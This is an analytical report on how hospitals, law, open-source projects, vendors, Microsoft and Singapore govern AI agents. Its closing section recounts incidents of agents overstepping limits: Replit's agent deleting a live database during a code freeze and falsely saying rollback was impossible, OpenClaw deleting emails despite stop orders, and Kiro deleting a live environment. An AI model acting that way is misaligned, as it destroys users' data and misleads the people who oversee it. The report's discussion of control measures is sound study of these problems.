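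The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend frequent checks on tools that inform or drive clinical decisions and periodic checks on tools that help with administration. That is sensible for software that only advises. But an agent that moves appointments is administrative, and its mistakes reach patients directly, whereas a doctor can catch a bad suggestion from a diagnostic tool. When deciding how often to check a tool, hospitals would do better to also consider whether anyone will see its output before it takes effect.

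CHAI (2026) released more detailed governance playbooks on May 27, covering eight subjects from organizational policy to managing outside suppliers, and the Joint Commission launched a certification the next week. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the certification is voluntary and does not validate individual products. A certificate is therefore evidence that a hospital has a process for overseeing AI, but not that its scheduling agent works. CHAI also has separate guidance on agents. According to a secondhand summary on the website Influential Women, it recommends a defined scope, limits on what an agent can read and write, and audit logs.

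The main criticism of the 2025 guidance is its cost. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a December 2025 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen note that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Large academic centers can test AI on their own patients, but a small hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had tested it for bias.

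Palmieri and colleagues also question why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. A hospital doesn't examine every new doctor from scratch because it can rely on a state licensing agency, but AI has no equivalent agency. The argument is persuasive for a model's general accuracy, which a central laboratory could measure once, but less so for agents, whose risks depend heavily on local permissions. An outside laboratory can't know, for example, that one clinic's agent has access to the whole appointment book.

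The guidance may also shift liability. It is not an accreditation requirement, but courts can use respected guidance to decide what counts as reasonable care. Palmieri and colleagues expect that a physician could cite it to argue that testing and monitoring were the hospital's job. A small hospital that couldn't afford the monitoring would then be in a difficult position, though a court might take its resources into account.

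### How hospital committees decide

CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, according to *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a panel at its leadership summit. CommonSpirit also dropped a vendor of AI note-taking software that couldn't meet its requirements on patient data. It has 260 AI tools in use. The committee can block proposals, but we can't judge how strict it is without knowing how many it received.

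Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee. Below the board, teams from several departments evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own areas, and aim to decide within 30 days. This puts decisions near people who understand the work, but may also mean a team judges a project it wants to run. Joyce and colleagues recommend a governance team separate from the team that deploys a tool, with no shared members if possible. They also find that clear accountability for each tool is often missing in practice, and a board charter can't supply that by itself.

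Allen told the panel about an AI tool that summarizes patient records. A nurse had written that housekeeping had turned over a room, and the tool summarized this as the care team having "cleaned the patient". A nurse reading this would probably be puzzled and check, but an agent using the summary to update a list of care tasks might mark the patient's bath as done.

### Where health systems let AI act first

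Healthmonix's *Beneath the Waterline* reports that Karandeep Singh, UC San Diego Health's chief health AI officer, divides clinical AI into three generations. The first two correspond to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. In the third, which Singh calls agentic, people set the limits and govern the system as a whole instead of each transaction. This last category is useful because it makes explicit that a particular action may go unreviewed, a possibility that "human on the loop" tends to obscure.

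UC San Diego began using AI to call patients about preparing for a colonoscopy in December 2025, and the system had completed more than 4,000 calls by May. Before the launch, staff ran more than 500 test calls, analyzed how the system might fail and had nurses try to make it go wrong. Healthmonix, an analytics company, reports on its blog that missed appointments fell from 10–15% to about 6%. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the drop. It also doesn't measure how often the AI gave patients wrong instructions.

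Other hospital systems described their limits on AI to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review in *Kill switches, guardrails* (April 2026). Their accounts and the AHA panel show a fairly consistent line between clinical and administrative work.

| Health system | What a person must approve or review | What AI may do first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCHealth, Colorado | Every clinical order and note | Administrative tasks, once an agent has proved accurate |
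| Yale New Haven Health | All clinical decision and diagnostic support | Operational tasks, once a model exceeds set benchmarks |
| CommonSpirit Health | Any AI diagnosis or action affecting a patient | Not specified |
| WellSpan Health, Pennsylvania | Every interaction, before the phone agent gains more autonomy | Patient calls within a narrow scope |
| Hoag Health System, California | Anything that influences a care decision | Nothing; it had no agents in April 2026 |

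These are executives' descriptions of their own systems, not audits, but some include practical detail. UCHealth keeps full logs and a switch that stops an agent immediately, and its administrative agents have no access to ordering. New agents can start in a shadow mode, in which staff compare what an agent would have done with what people did. Yale New Haven has an agent that closes IT help requests, much like the agent in the Canadian government's example, which closed cases by accident. Yale New Haven lets such agents act alone only after extensive human checking, and audits them periodically afterward.

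WellSpan's phone agent handles more than 140,000 calls a month, and WellSpan's chief operating officer told the AHA panel that a person reviews all of the agent's cases. If each review took one minute, reviewing every call would take more than 2,300 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time employees. A hospital could pay for that during a trial, but the expense would create steady pressure to review only a sample.

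The distinction between clinical and administrative work is convenient because hospitals already organize themselves around it, but the heart clinic's agent shows a weakness in that distinction. Most of these hospital systems would probably class rescheduling as administrative, and the agent could then delay a patient's care without placing or changing a medical order.

### What a clinician answers for

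At UCHealth, AI can prepare an order in advance, but a clinician must click "accept" before it takes effect. Richard Zane, the chief medical and innovation officer, attributed this limit to regulation, liability and culture rather than to what the models can do. Hoag's chief digital officer, Kathy Azeez-Narain, said that once AI influences a care decision, "the physician owns that outcome".

The Kansas template applies the same principle to notes that AI drafts from a recorded consultation. The clinician who signs the note takes on full professional and legal accountability for it. This is fair if the clinician was in the room and has time to read two paragraphs, but less so if a prepared order draws on lab results and old notes that would take ten minutes to check, and the clinician has another patient waiting.

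Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that gives four conditions for real oversight. A clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. An "accept" button provides the ability to intervene and usually the authority to challenge. Only the employer can provide the time, by scheduling fewer patients or asking for fewer approvals. The template does require some of the knowledge, since clinicians may use high-risk AI only for tasks they could perform without it.

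*Who's really in the loop?*, a paper in The Lancet, goes further and calls human oversight of medical AI more symbolic than protective. It argues that current rules hide the institution's part by holding individuals responsible, even though they work under too much pressure to question the output. This is the moral crumple zone in a hospital. The paper's conclusion seems too broad to cover every task, because a pharmacist or doctor who reads a short order can catch a wrong dose. It fits long queues of routine approvals much better.

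Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) notes that physicians remain answerable to their licensing boards when AI is involved. It gives the example of AI advice that follows a standard protocol for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but overlooks the patient's kidney failure. The standard treatment includes a lot of intravenous fluid, which failing kidneys may be unable to clear. A board could reasonably expect a doctor to know about this risk.

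Federal policy gives vendors a reason to keep a doctor in the process. Palmieri and colleagues explain that the Food and Drug Administration concentrates its enforcement on automated AI with no physician in the loop. A product that has a doctor click to approve its output may therefore attract less scrutiny than one that doesn't, even if doctors almost always approve.

### Utah's staged approach to AI prescribing

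Utah is trying a different arrangement, in which physicians check an AI prescriber less closely as it treats more patients. In June, the Trump administration announced its support for an earlier AI prescribing experiment in the state, according to Becker's *Physicians react to White House AI push*. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that another state-approved pilot, which began on October 5, lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

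PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) sorts clinical AI into four levels: assistive, semi-autonomous, supervised autonomy and fully autonomous. Most commercial products are still at the first two. Nolla's system starts at roughly the second level and moves to the third within a few hundred patients.

The short list of treatments limits the damage from any single mistake, much as least privilege does for an office agent. The thresholds are also public, whereas UCHealth and Yale New Haven let agents earn autonomy without publishing a number. But reaching the hundredth patient shows only that a hundred people signed up, which is not evidence of safety. The decision should depend on how the AI did with those patients.

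For the first step, the most useful evidence would be how often physicians changed or refused a prescription, and why. In an early pilot by another company, Doctronic, physicians agreed with 97% of the AI's recommendations on renewing prescriptions, according to Healthmonix. At that rate, physicians would disagree with the AI about roughly three of every hundred acne patients. Those disagreements would be unimportant if they were about the strength of a cream, but a reason to stop if the AI had missed three allergies. Renewals are also easier because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Ideally, the physician would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, since a physician who sees a plausible answer first may simply accept it.

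If physicians found no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none in 500 patients, the upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for a mild cream, but it wouldn't be for a drug that can cause lasting harm. Even if the overall rate is low, it could be higher in a small group, such as patients with darker skin, on whom acne can look different.

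In the second stage, a patient may have started the treatment before the physician reviews the case. To justify moving on to reviewing samples of cases, Nolla should show how quickly physicians reviewed cases and whether the company reached patients with bad prescriptions in time. It should also report how patients fared. Acne treatments commonly take weeks to work, so if people enroll quickly, the pilot could pass its 500th patient before anyone knows whether the first hundred improved.

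Weekly samples usually catch common errors but often miss rare ones. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients in a week and makes a serious mistake with ten of them. A random sample of 20 would have about an 18% chance of including any of the ten. To find such mistakes, physicians would need a larger sample, or one weighted toward risky cases, along with reports from pharmacists and patients.

By this stage, physicians no longer consider most patients individually, so it is unfair to blame a physician for a particular bad prescription. Responsibility rests mainly with the company and whoever decided that the earlier results justified less review. That person's name and reasons should be recorded, just as they should be for a prescription.

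The results may also go out of date. As Managed Healthcare Executive warns, an AI system that changes itself may behave quite differently within months of approval. A good record over 500 patients is evidence about the version that treated them. If Nolla changed the model substantially, returning to physician approval for a time would be the cautious course, though it would delay prescriptions.

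## Policy texts and review practice at firms and software projects

Lawyers answer to a licensing body for their own work, and their profession issued guidance on AI early. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI tools, which it describes as software that creates content in response to a user's prompts. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and confidentiality, to these tools. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Law firm managers must set clear policies on permitted uses. The opinion is advisory, since the states set and enforce the binding rules.

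Suppose a lawyer tells an agent to email a draft settlement to a client, and the agent also copies the opposing lawyer, whose address appears in the thread. The advice on checking output covers the draft, which may have been flawless. Two older duties that the opinion applies to AI are more useful here. Lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized disclosure of client information, however it happens. They must also supervise assistants who aren't lawyers, and supervising a paralegal includes deciding what the paralegal may send without asking. A disciplinary board could therefore ask why the agent could send email at all, even though the opinion defines AI by the content it creates.

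### Software projects that require a human author

Open-source software projects had a different reason to write AI rules. Anyone can propose a change to the code, usually in a "pull request", and a maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews it before merging it. AI has made changes much easier to propose but not to review.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six projects and foundations: LLVM (software for building compilers), matplotlib and SymPy (Python libraries for charts and algebra), the OpenInfra Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation. All six faced the same rise in AI-written contributions, so differences between their policies should mostly reflect governance choices. Manita and Amari scored each policy from 0 to 5 on six topics they had chosen in advance: disclosure, responsibility, human oversight,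 licensing, enforcement and maintainers' workload.

| Project | What contributors must do | Rule on autonomous agents | Score out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLVM | Review all AI output, label substantial use, be able to answer questions | Banned from acting without human approval | 20 |
| matplotlib | Understand the change and explain why it is right | Banned from interacting directly with the project | 18 |
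| OpenInfra | Understand and label AI-generated content | None | 18 |
| SymPy | Understand and defend AI-generated code | None | 12 |
| Apache | Check licensing; labels recommended | None | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | Check licensing and the AI tool's terms | None | 7 |

Only LLVM and matplotlib address autonomous agents. The other four hold the contributor responsible but don't cover contributions that no person made.

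LLVM's "AI Tool Use Policy" lets contributors use whatever tools they like, as long as there is a human in the loop. The contributor must read everything the AI wrote before asking anyone else to review it, and is "always the author and is fully accountable". The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and automated reviewers that post comments no one has read first. The one exception is a bot that the project's council separately approved to help maintain a particular set of build files.

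LLVM has in effect kept the tool framing accurate by banning unsupervised agents, which would make it false. That position is consistent for a project that can do without such agents. A delivery firm that bought an agent to send messages overnight couldn't adopt the same rule and still use the agent for that purpose.

Matplotlib's ban covers "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project", which includes opening pull requests and posting comments. Maintainers relied on it in February 2026 to close an agent's pull request. The project may ban users or report them to GitHub, which hosts its code, if they harm the project through irresponsible use of AI.

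LLVM's wording improved as the project debated it. An earlier draft had vague clauses about "owning the contribution", according to It's FOSS, a Linux news site. The later version told contributors to review their work and be ready to answer questions about it. Maintainers can check this by asking questions, whereas a promise of ownership only establishes who is to blame. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the change that added the policy to the project's documentation, gives a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025 as the reason. Reid Kleckner, who proposed the policy, closed the pull request in January 2026. When announcing the policy's approval, a council member named Alex wrote that the council expects to refine the text with experience.

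Manita and Amari read LLVM's policy as stricter than it is. They write that contributors must answer reviewers' questions without referring back to the AI, and conclude that LLVM demands more than the human-oversight article of the EU AI Act. LLVM only expects contributors to "be able to answer questions about their work during review", and discourages them from passing a maintainer's feedback to a language model. A contributor who consulted a chatbot before replying would come close to violating the policy without clearly doing so.

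Some scores also conflict with the study's own scale, which reserves 4 and 5 for rules that explicitly cover autonomous agents. OpenInfra gets a 5 for disclosure and Apache a 4 for licensing, although the study finds that neither policy addresses agents. OpenInfra gets the same total as matplotlib, which has a ban and a penalty. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how ready a project is for agents, and Manita and Amari want independent coders to repeat the scoring. Their finding about which policies mention agents doesn't depend on the scores.

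### SymPy's failed amendment

SymPy adopted its first AI policy only weeks before an agent submitted code to the project in February 2026. Contributors then noticed that the policy assumed a person was operating the AI. One statement of the problem read, "In the agent case no human will be held accountable". On February 13 Jassem Manita, later one of the study's two authors, proposed an amendment on autonomous agents. The proposal was linked to a request to restrict such agents and add a checkbox confirming that a human had verified the submission.

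The amendment's pull request was closed on March 9 without being merged, and the linked request was still open on May 7. Manita and Amari don't explain why the amendment failed. Manita's involvement in the amendment is a reason to read the study's criticism of SymPy with some care, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the policy's wording.

The checkbox would probably have achieved little, because an agent that can open a pull request can also tick a box. *Detecting Shadow AI* found the same weakness in its on-screen notice. The restriction would have been more useful, because it would have let a maintainer close an agent's submission without first judging the code. SymPy's contributors flagged and rejected this submission anyway. The missing rule did little harm because nobody outside the project can change its code until a maintainer merges the change. An office agent with permission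 to edit customer records can change them without such approval.

### When someone else has to do the checking

Most workplace policies tell people to check the output of any AI they use. If a contributor to an open-source project skips this check, the work passes to a maintainer who never chose to use the AI. LLVM calls such an unchecked submission an "extractive contribution" because it takes more time to review than it is worth to the project. Maintainers can reply with a standard message asking the contributor to justify the submission, and moderators can lock the conversation if the contributor doesn't improve the work. LLVM also forbids using AI on tasks set aside for beginners, because those tasks are meant to train new contributors.

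The policies do much less to control the volume of submissions. Manita and Amari found that none of the six limits how many a person or an agent can make. High volume became a problem for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. On February 1, 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended a program that paid for reports of security flaws. AI-generated reports had been arriving at roughly eight times the normal rate, and none proved valid, whereas more than 15% of reports had been valid before.

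A stronger attribution rule wouldn't have helped curl much, because maintainers still lose hours reviewing fifty worthless reports even when they know who sent them. Firms can have the same problem if one department's agent fills another department's approval queue. A sensible rule would make the department that runs the agent pay for the reviewers' time, or cap how much the agent can send them.

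### What vendors leave to their customers

Companies that sell coding agents also expect the user to check the work. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analyzed 14 terms of service and related documents covering nine AI coding tools. Two researchers read the documents independently and coded how they handle ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use.

Vendors of AI tools typically give customers the rights to the tool's output and make them responsible for its accuracy and legality. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, using human review where appropriate. GitHub's terms require users to ensure that code suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Replit and Cursor also require users to indemnify them, meaning to cover their losses from certain claims.

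Some terms of service already address agents. Anthropic's consumer terms cover "Actions", including the manipulation of software, and put their use solely at the user's own risk. They cap the company's total liability at the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. If a freelancer's $20-a-month agent deleted a client's order history, the freelancer could recover a few hundred dollars at most under such a cap, and only after establishing that the vendor was liable.

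Treude mainly criticizes the terms for treating delegation as ordinary use. Users bear the same responsibility whether they accepted one line of code or let an agent change forty files unattended. A vendor can fairly reply that it can't know when a customer has connected the agent to a live database. That reply doesn't work for a weakness in the model or a risky default setting, because the vendor can see patterns across many customers, while each customer sees only its own failures. Treude adds that developers may see the terms only when they create an account, and that products rarely show them the duties they have accepted.

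OpenAI's terms for business customers contain a fairer arrangement. The company will indemnify customers for some claims over output unless they disabled or ignored its safety features, a condition within their control. The protection doesn't cover beta services, however, and vendors often release new agent features in beta.

Treude's sample is uneven, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is. It includes Anthropic's consumer terms but not its commercial terms, which a large firm would sign and might negotiate. The only Amazon document is a 2023 service level agreement for a coding assistant, and Treude never quotes it in the findings. The effect of the terms also depends on who accepted them. An employee who signs up for an agent with a personal account may have agreed to an indemnity that the employer's lawyers would have refused.

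Some responsibilities can't be transferred by contract. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that whether a firm can safely hand a task to outside AI depends on how hard it is to check the output and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else. Extracting dates from invoices is a good candidate because the dates are easy to check and a vendor can take responsibility for them. Checking a legal filing takes expertise, and the lawyer keeps the professional duty for it whatever a vendor promises. In such cases, they argue, the firm should keep the evidence, review and sign-off in-house even if an outside agent does most of the work. They illustrate this theory with examples and haven't tested it on firms, but it explains why a contract alone wouldn't satisfy the ABA.

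### Microsoft's rules for customers and for itself

Microsoft builds, sells and uses AI, so it has written rules for several of these roles. Its older customer terms, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, required strong technical limits on an application's inputs and outputs. Its 2025 code for customers expressly covers applications that make decisions or take actions autonomously, and the required controls extend to "decisions made and actions taken". This is a change from regulating content to regulating actions. Customers still have to build those controls, although Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for parts of finished services such as Microsoft Copilot.

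Teams at Microsoft follow the company's Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rewritten version with separate chapters on the duties of developers and deployers. This separation gives investigators two sets of decisions to examine after a mistake. Microsoft also adjusted the safeguards to account for agents and added requirements for riskier uses. The report is the company's own account of its rules, not an audit.

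Microsoft's advice on its employees' use of AI began with the risks of chatbots. Its *Empowering our employees with generative AI while keeping the company secure* (2024) warns that sensitive data could reach the wrong people and that outsiders could attack the models. By late 2026, Microsoft's chief executive was also worried about what a model might do with access the company had given it.

### Treating models as insider risks

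In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should manage AI models as they manage powerful insiders. Security staff use "insider risk" for the danger that employees or contractors will misuse legitimate access, make a serious mistake with it or lose control of it to an attacker.

Nadella argues that engineers could trace a traditional program's behavior to particular code, but they can't trace a model's output to particular training data or settings inside the model. Companies nevertheless give models their most sensitive data and let them take important actions. Any capable actor with that access can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, so a model can cause harm without being malicious. Nadella therefore wants the controls on what a model can access and do to be outside the model, where it can't alter them. He traces this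 to a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

Companies can use models to test one another, but Nadella warns that this may produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque model watching another. He wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and he says no model should be the only check on its own work. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from another of his seven principles, that someone with the proper authority must have a way to halt a model at any moment, even if it hasn't finished its task.

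Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November, adding that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely (2026), who writes about AI and accountability, compares this with how companies handle financial authority in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*. A brilliant analyst doesn't get to sign for the company's money, because ability and permission are separate questions. Neely thinks most companies settle both for an agent with a single click.

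This approach keeps the tool framing's attribution rule and applies it to organizations. Nadella writes, "We simply can't outsource responsibility for what intelligence does on our behalf." He drops the review assumption, since the safeguards have to work even when the model has gone wrong and nobody has read its output. The comparison with insiders is about access and doesn't give the model moral standing.

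People already put guards on saws and emergency stops in factories without thinking of the machines as staff, and a defender of the tool framing could raise this as an objection. But an agent that reads email poses two problems that a saw doesn't, because it has a login and a stranger can send it a message that changes what it does.

The comparison with employees fails on deterrence because, as DeBardeleben notes, an agent has no career to protect. A company can apply the access controls and logging from its insider-threat program to agents, but warnings and disciplinary hearings won't deter them.

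The emergency brake is most useful for long tasks. If the delivery agent works through a database for six hours, a supervisor who spots the problem in the first hour can save most of the records. Nadella's hope for "actions we can always contain" is too optimistic when an agent sends 400 emails in a minute. A firm would need to hold those emails until someone approves them. His essay is also advice from the head of a company that sells AI and security products, and it doesn't specify which of these controls Microsoft has in place.

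### A code of conduct for models

A month earlier, on September 14, Microsoft's AI division had published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the division's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

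Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, explains that the code's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. Models may not help with chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

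The last of these would matter in an ordinary office. Suppose the delivery firm blocks its agent from attaching files to emails. An agent trained only to finish its task might upload the price list to a public web page and send customers the link. Under the draft code, the agent should instead report that it couldn't send the file.

The code departs from the tool framing mainly by rejecting the claim that tools are neutral. Microsoft accepts that its training choices affect whether a model respects a limit when the user isn't watching, so whether the result is good or bad can't depend only on the user's intentions. The company remains firm about AI's status, however, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) quotes its guiding idea that "people matter more than AI".

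An employer can't use the draft as an acceptable-use policy, because it governs models, not employees. A manager can't learn from it who must approve an agent's email, or whom to discipline if the agent sends the wrong one. At publication, Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft to train models. The company planned to revise it by the end of 2026 and use the revision to guide development from 2027.

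Even a model trained on the final version could violate it, much as the security engineer's email agent lost its instruction to ask before deleting, so Nadella's outside controls are the natural complement.

### Singapore's framework for deployers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 as guidance for organizations that deploy AI agents. The framework is voluntary, and it applies whether an organization builds its agents or buys them.

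It asks deployers to start by choosing suitable tasks and limiting what an agent can reach. They should then make particular people accountable and decide when a person must approve an action, especially one that is risky or hard to reverse. Technical controls and testing follow, along with information and training for the people who use the agents. This order is sensible because restricting an agent's access first leaves fewer actions to approve, so a firm can ask its reviewers to check those properly.

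Unlike most acceptable-use policies, the framework gives the user only part of the responsibility. Before any employee types an instruction, the organization has to decide what the agent may do. The delivery firm would have to decide whether the agent can email customers at all, and who approves a message to more than a handful of them. Because the framework is voluntary, its publication doesn't show that any firm has made such decisions. A firm that claims to follow it could support the claim by publishing a list of the actions its agents may take on their own.

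### Owners, inherited access and forgotten instructions

Elsayed and Jones (2026) are researchers at Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, they asked ten people who work on AI governance at large firms, or advise such firms, what goes wrong as firms add agents. Some companies had let staff without technical training create thousands of agents using simple building tools, and nobody could say who was in charge of many of the agents.

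One interviewee in healthcare described how this can bypass a hospital's access rules. An employee who is allowed to see patient records creates an agent that runs with that employee's permissions. The employee then shares the agent with a colleague who isn't allowed to see the records, and the colleague asks it a question and gets an answer drawn from those records. Each person's action looks harmless, and the access system records only that an authorized account opened a file.

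A rule that "the user is responsible" doesn't identify the right person here. The colleague was the user at the time, but the creator's permissions made the leak possible, and the firm's software let people share agents this way. The firm could prevent the leak by giving the agent its own identity, with access limited to its task. It could also check the asker's permissions before the agent answers.

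Nearly all the interviewees wanted to start with an inventory of agents that shows who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is still active. They also wanted a short record for each agent, listing the systems it can reach and how much it may do alone. One insisted that a human must validate any change to machinery settings. Other organizations already have some of these measures in force. Millersville University requires a named human supervisor for every agent, UCHealth says it keeps full logs and an immediate stop switch, and LLVM approved its one exception for a single job.

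An owner also needs to maintain the agent's instructions. Hydari and Muzaffar use "rule debt" for the work that builds up when a firm's rules move out of its official systems and into prompts. Suppose an employee at the delivery firm tells an agent to offer refunds only for delays of more than five days. The company later changes the limit to three days and updates its website. Nobody knows about the prompt, so the agent keeps refusing refunds that customers are owed.

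In an ordinary refund system, that limit would have an owner, a record of changes and perhaps a test, but in a prompt it may have none of these. The firm is still responsible for every refusal. A person approving each refusal would catch the mistake only if they knew the new rule and remembered to check the refusal against it. Storing the instructions in one place, with a date and an owner, would take less work and be more reliable.

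### What surveys of firms measure

For its study, Credo AI also surveyed 370 executives who help make decisions about AI governance. About 80% rated automatic safeguards that block an agent from violating policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% rated audit trails the same way. Elsayed and Jones report that 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as "highly critical".

The 40% figure for human oversight can't be compared directly with the other two, because it counts only the top rating and they combine the top two. The survey still suggests that many executives want controls that work without a person watching, which is consistent with Nadella's argument.

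The paper doesn't show how many firms have such controls, because an executive can call an audit trail critical while the company's agents run without one. It also doesn't explain how the 370 executives were recruited, and its sponsor sells products that meet the needs the paper reports. To measure adoption, a survey would have to sample firms at random and ask to see each firm's written rule on which actions its agents may take without approval. If asked only whether such a rule exists, an executive could honestly say yes because of a policy that tells staff to check what a chatbot writes.

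## Incidents in which agents caused harm, and who was blamed

Five incidents that became public between July 2025 and September 2026 forced vendors, employers and users to explain who was at fault when an agent did damage, and their answers differed. Replit blamed its own product for deleting a customer's database, while Amazon blamed user error for an outage that involved a coding agent it had built.

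### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. The agent had access to the production database, the live one that holds real records. It deleted that database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a directive to show all proposed changes before making them.

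Afterward, the agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", and Tom's Hardware reports that it rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. A language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of what went wrong, and this agent was also wrong about whether the damage could be undone. It told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version, but he wrote in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) confirms that he recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

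The safeguard that failed was Lemkin's instruction to the agent not to change anything, which the software didn't enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Replit also promised to enforce code freezes.

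Lemkin's complaint used the tool framing. In a post that The Stack quotes, he wrote, "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool," and then asked how anyone could use it on live systems if it ignored orders. His complaint resembles Matthias's example of the exploding candle, in which the user takes ordinary care and the manufacturer is to blame. Masad more or less agreed with Lemkin.

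### The inbox agent that lost its instruction

Summer Yue works at Meta on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. The agent still had the access to delete messages.

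The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session so the model can keep working. Yue believes her instruction was lost at that point. The agent began deleting old messages in bulk. She told it to stop several times within three minutes, but it kept going until she ran to the computer.

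Accounts of the harm vary. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, while an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds of emails. UCF's warning about agents appears to retell the incident loosely, with a security engineer who unplugs the computer. The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but might have missed something.

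Yue blamed herself, calling it a "rookie mistake". She had chosen the agent, connected it to her email and knew more about such risks than almost anyone, so the attribution rule fits her well. But she had followed Stanford's advice to try the agent on a small scale first, and that trial couldn't reveal a fault that appeared only with a large inbox. The agent's designers are partly responsible, since their software could drop a user's restriction without warning and kept running after she told it to stop.

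The only new rule applied to the agent. According to 3DTested, the agent edited a memory file whose contents survive compaction. That makes the instruction harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it.

### Amazon and its Kiro agent

The facts are more disputed in the case of Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let Kiro make changes to a live system. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to GeekWire's summary, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its changes.

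Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

The newspaper's account and Amazon's rebuttal conflict less than the rebuttal's tone suggests. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did. In its rebuttal, Amazon explained why the agent was able to do it, and didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent made this one. The objection is reasonable, because an engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a fault. But it doesn't refute Amazon's explanation,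 since a role with narrower permissions would have stopped either the engineer or the agent.

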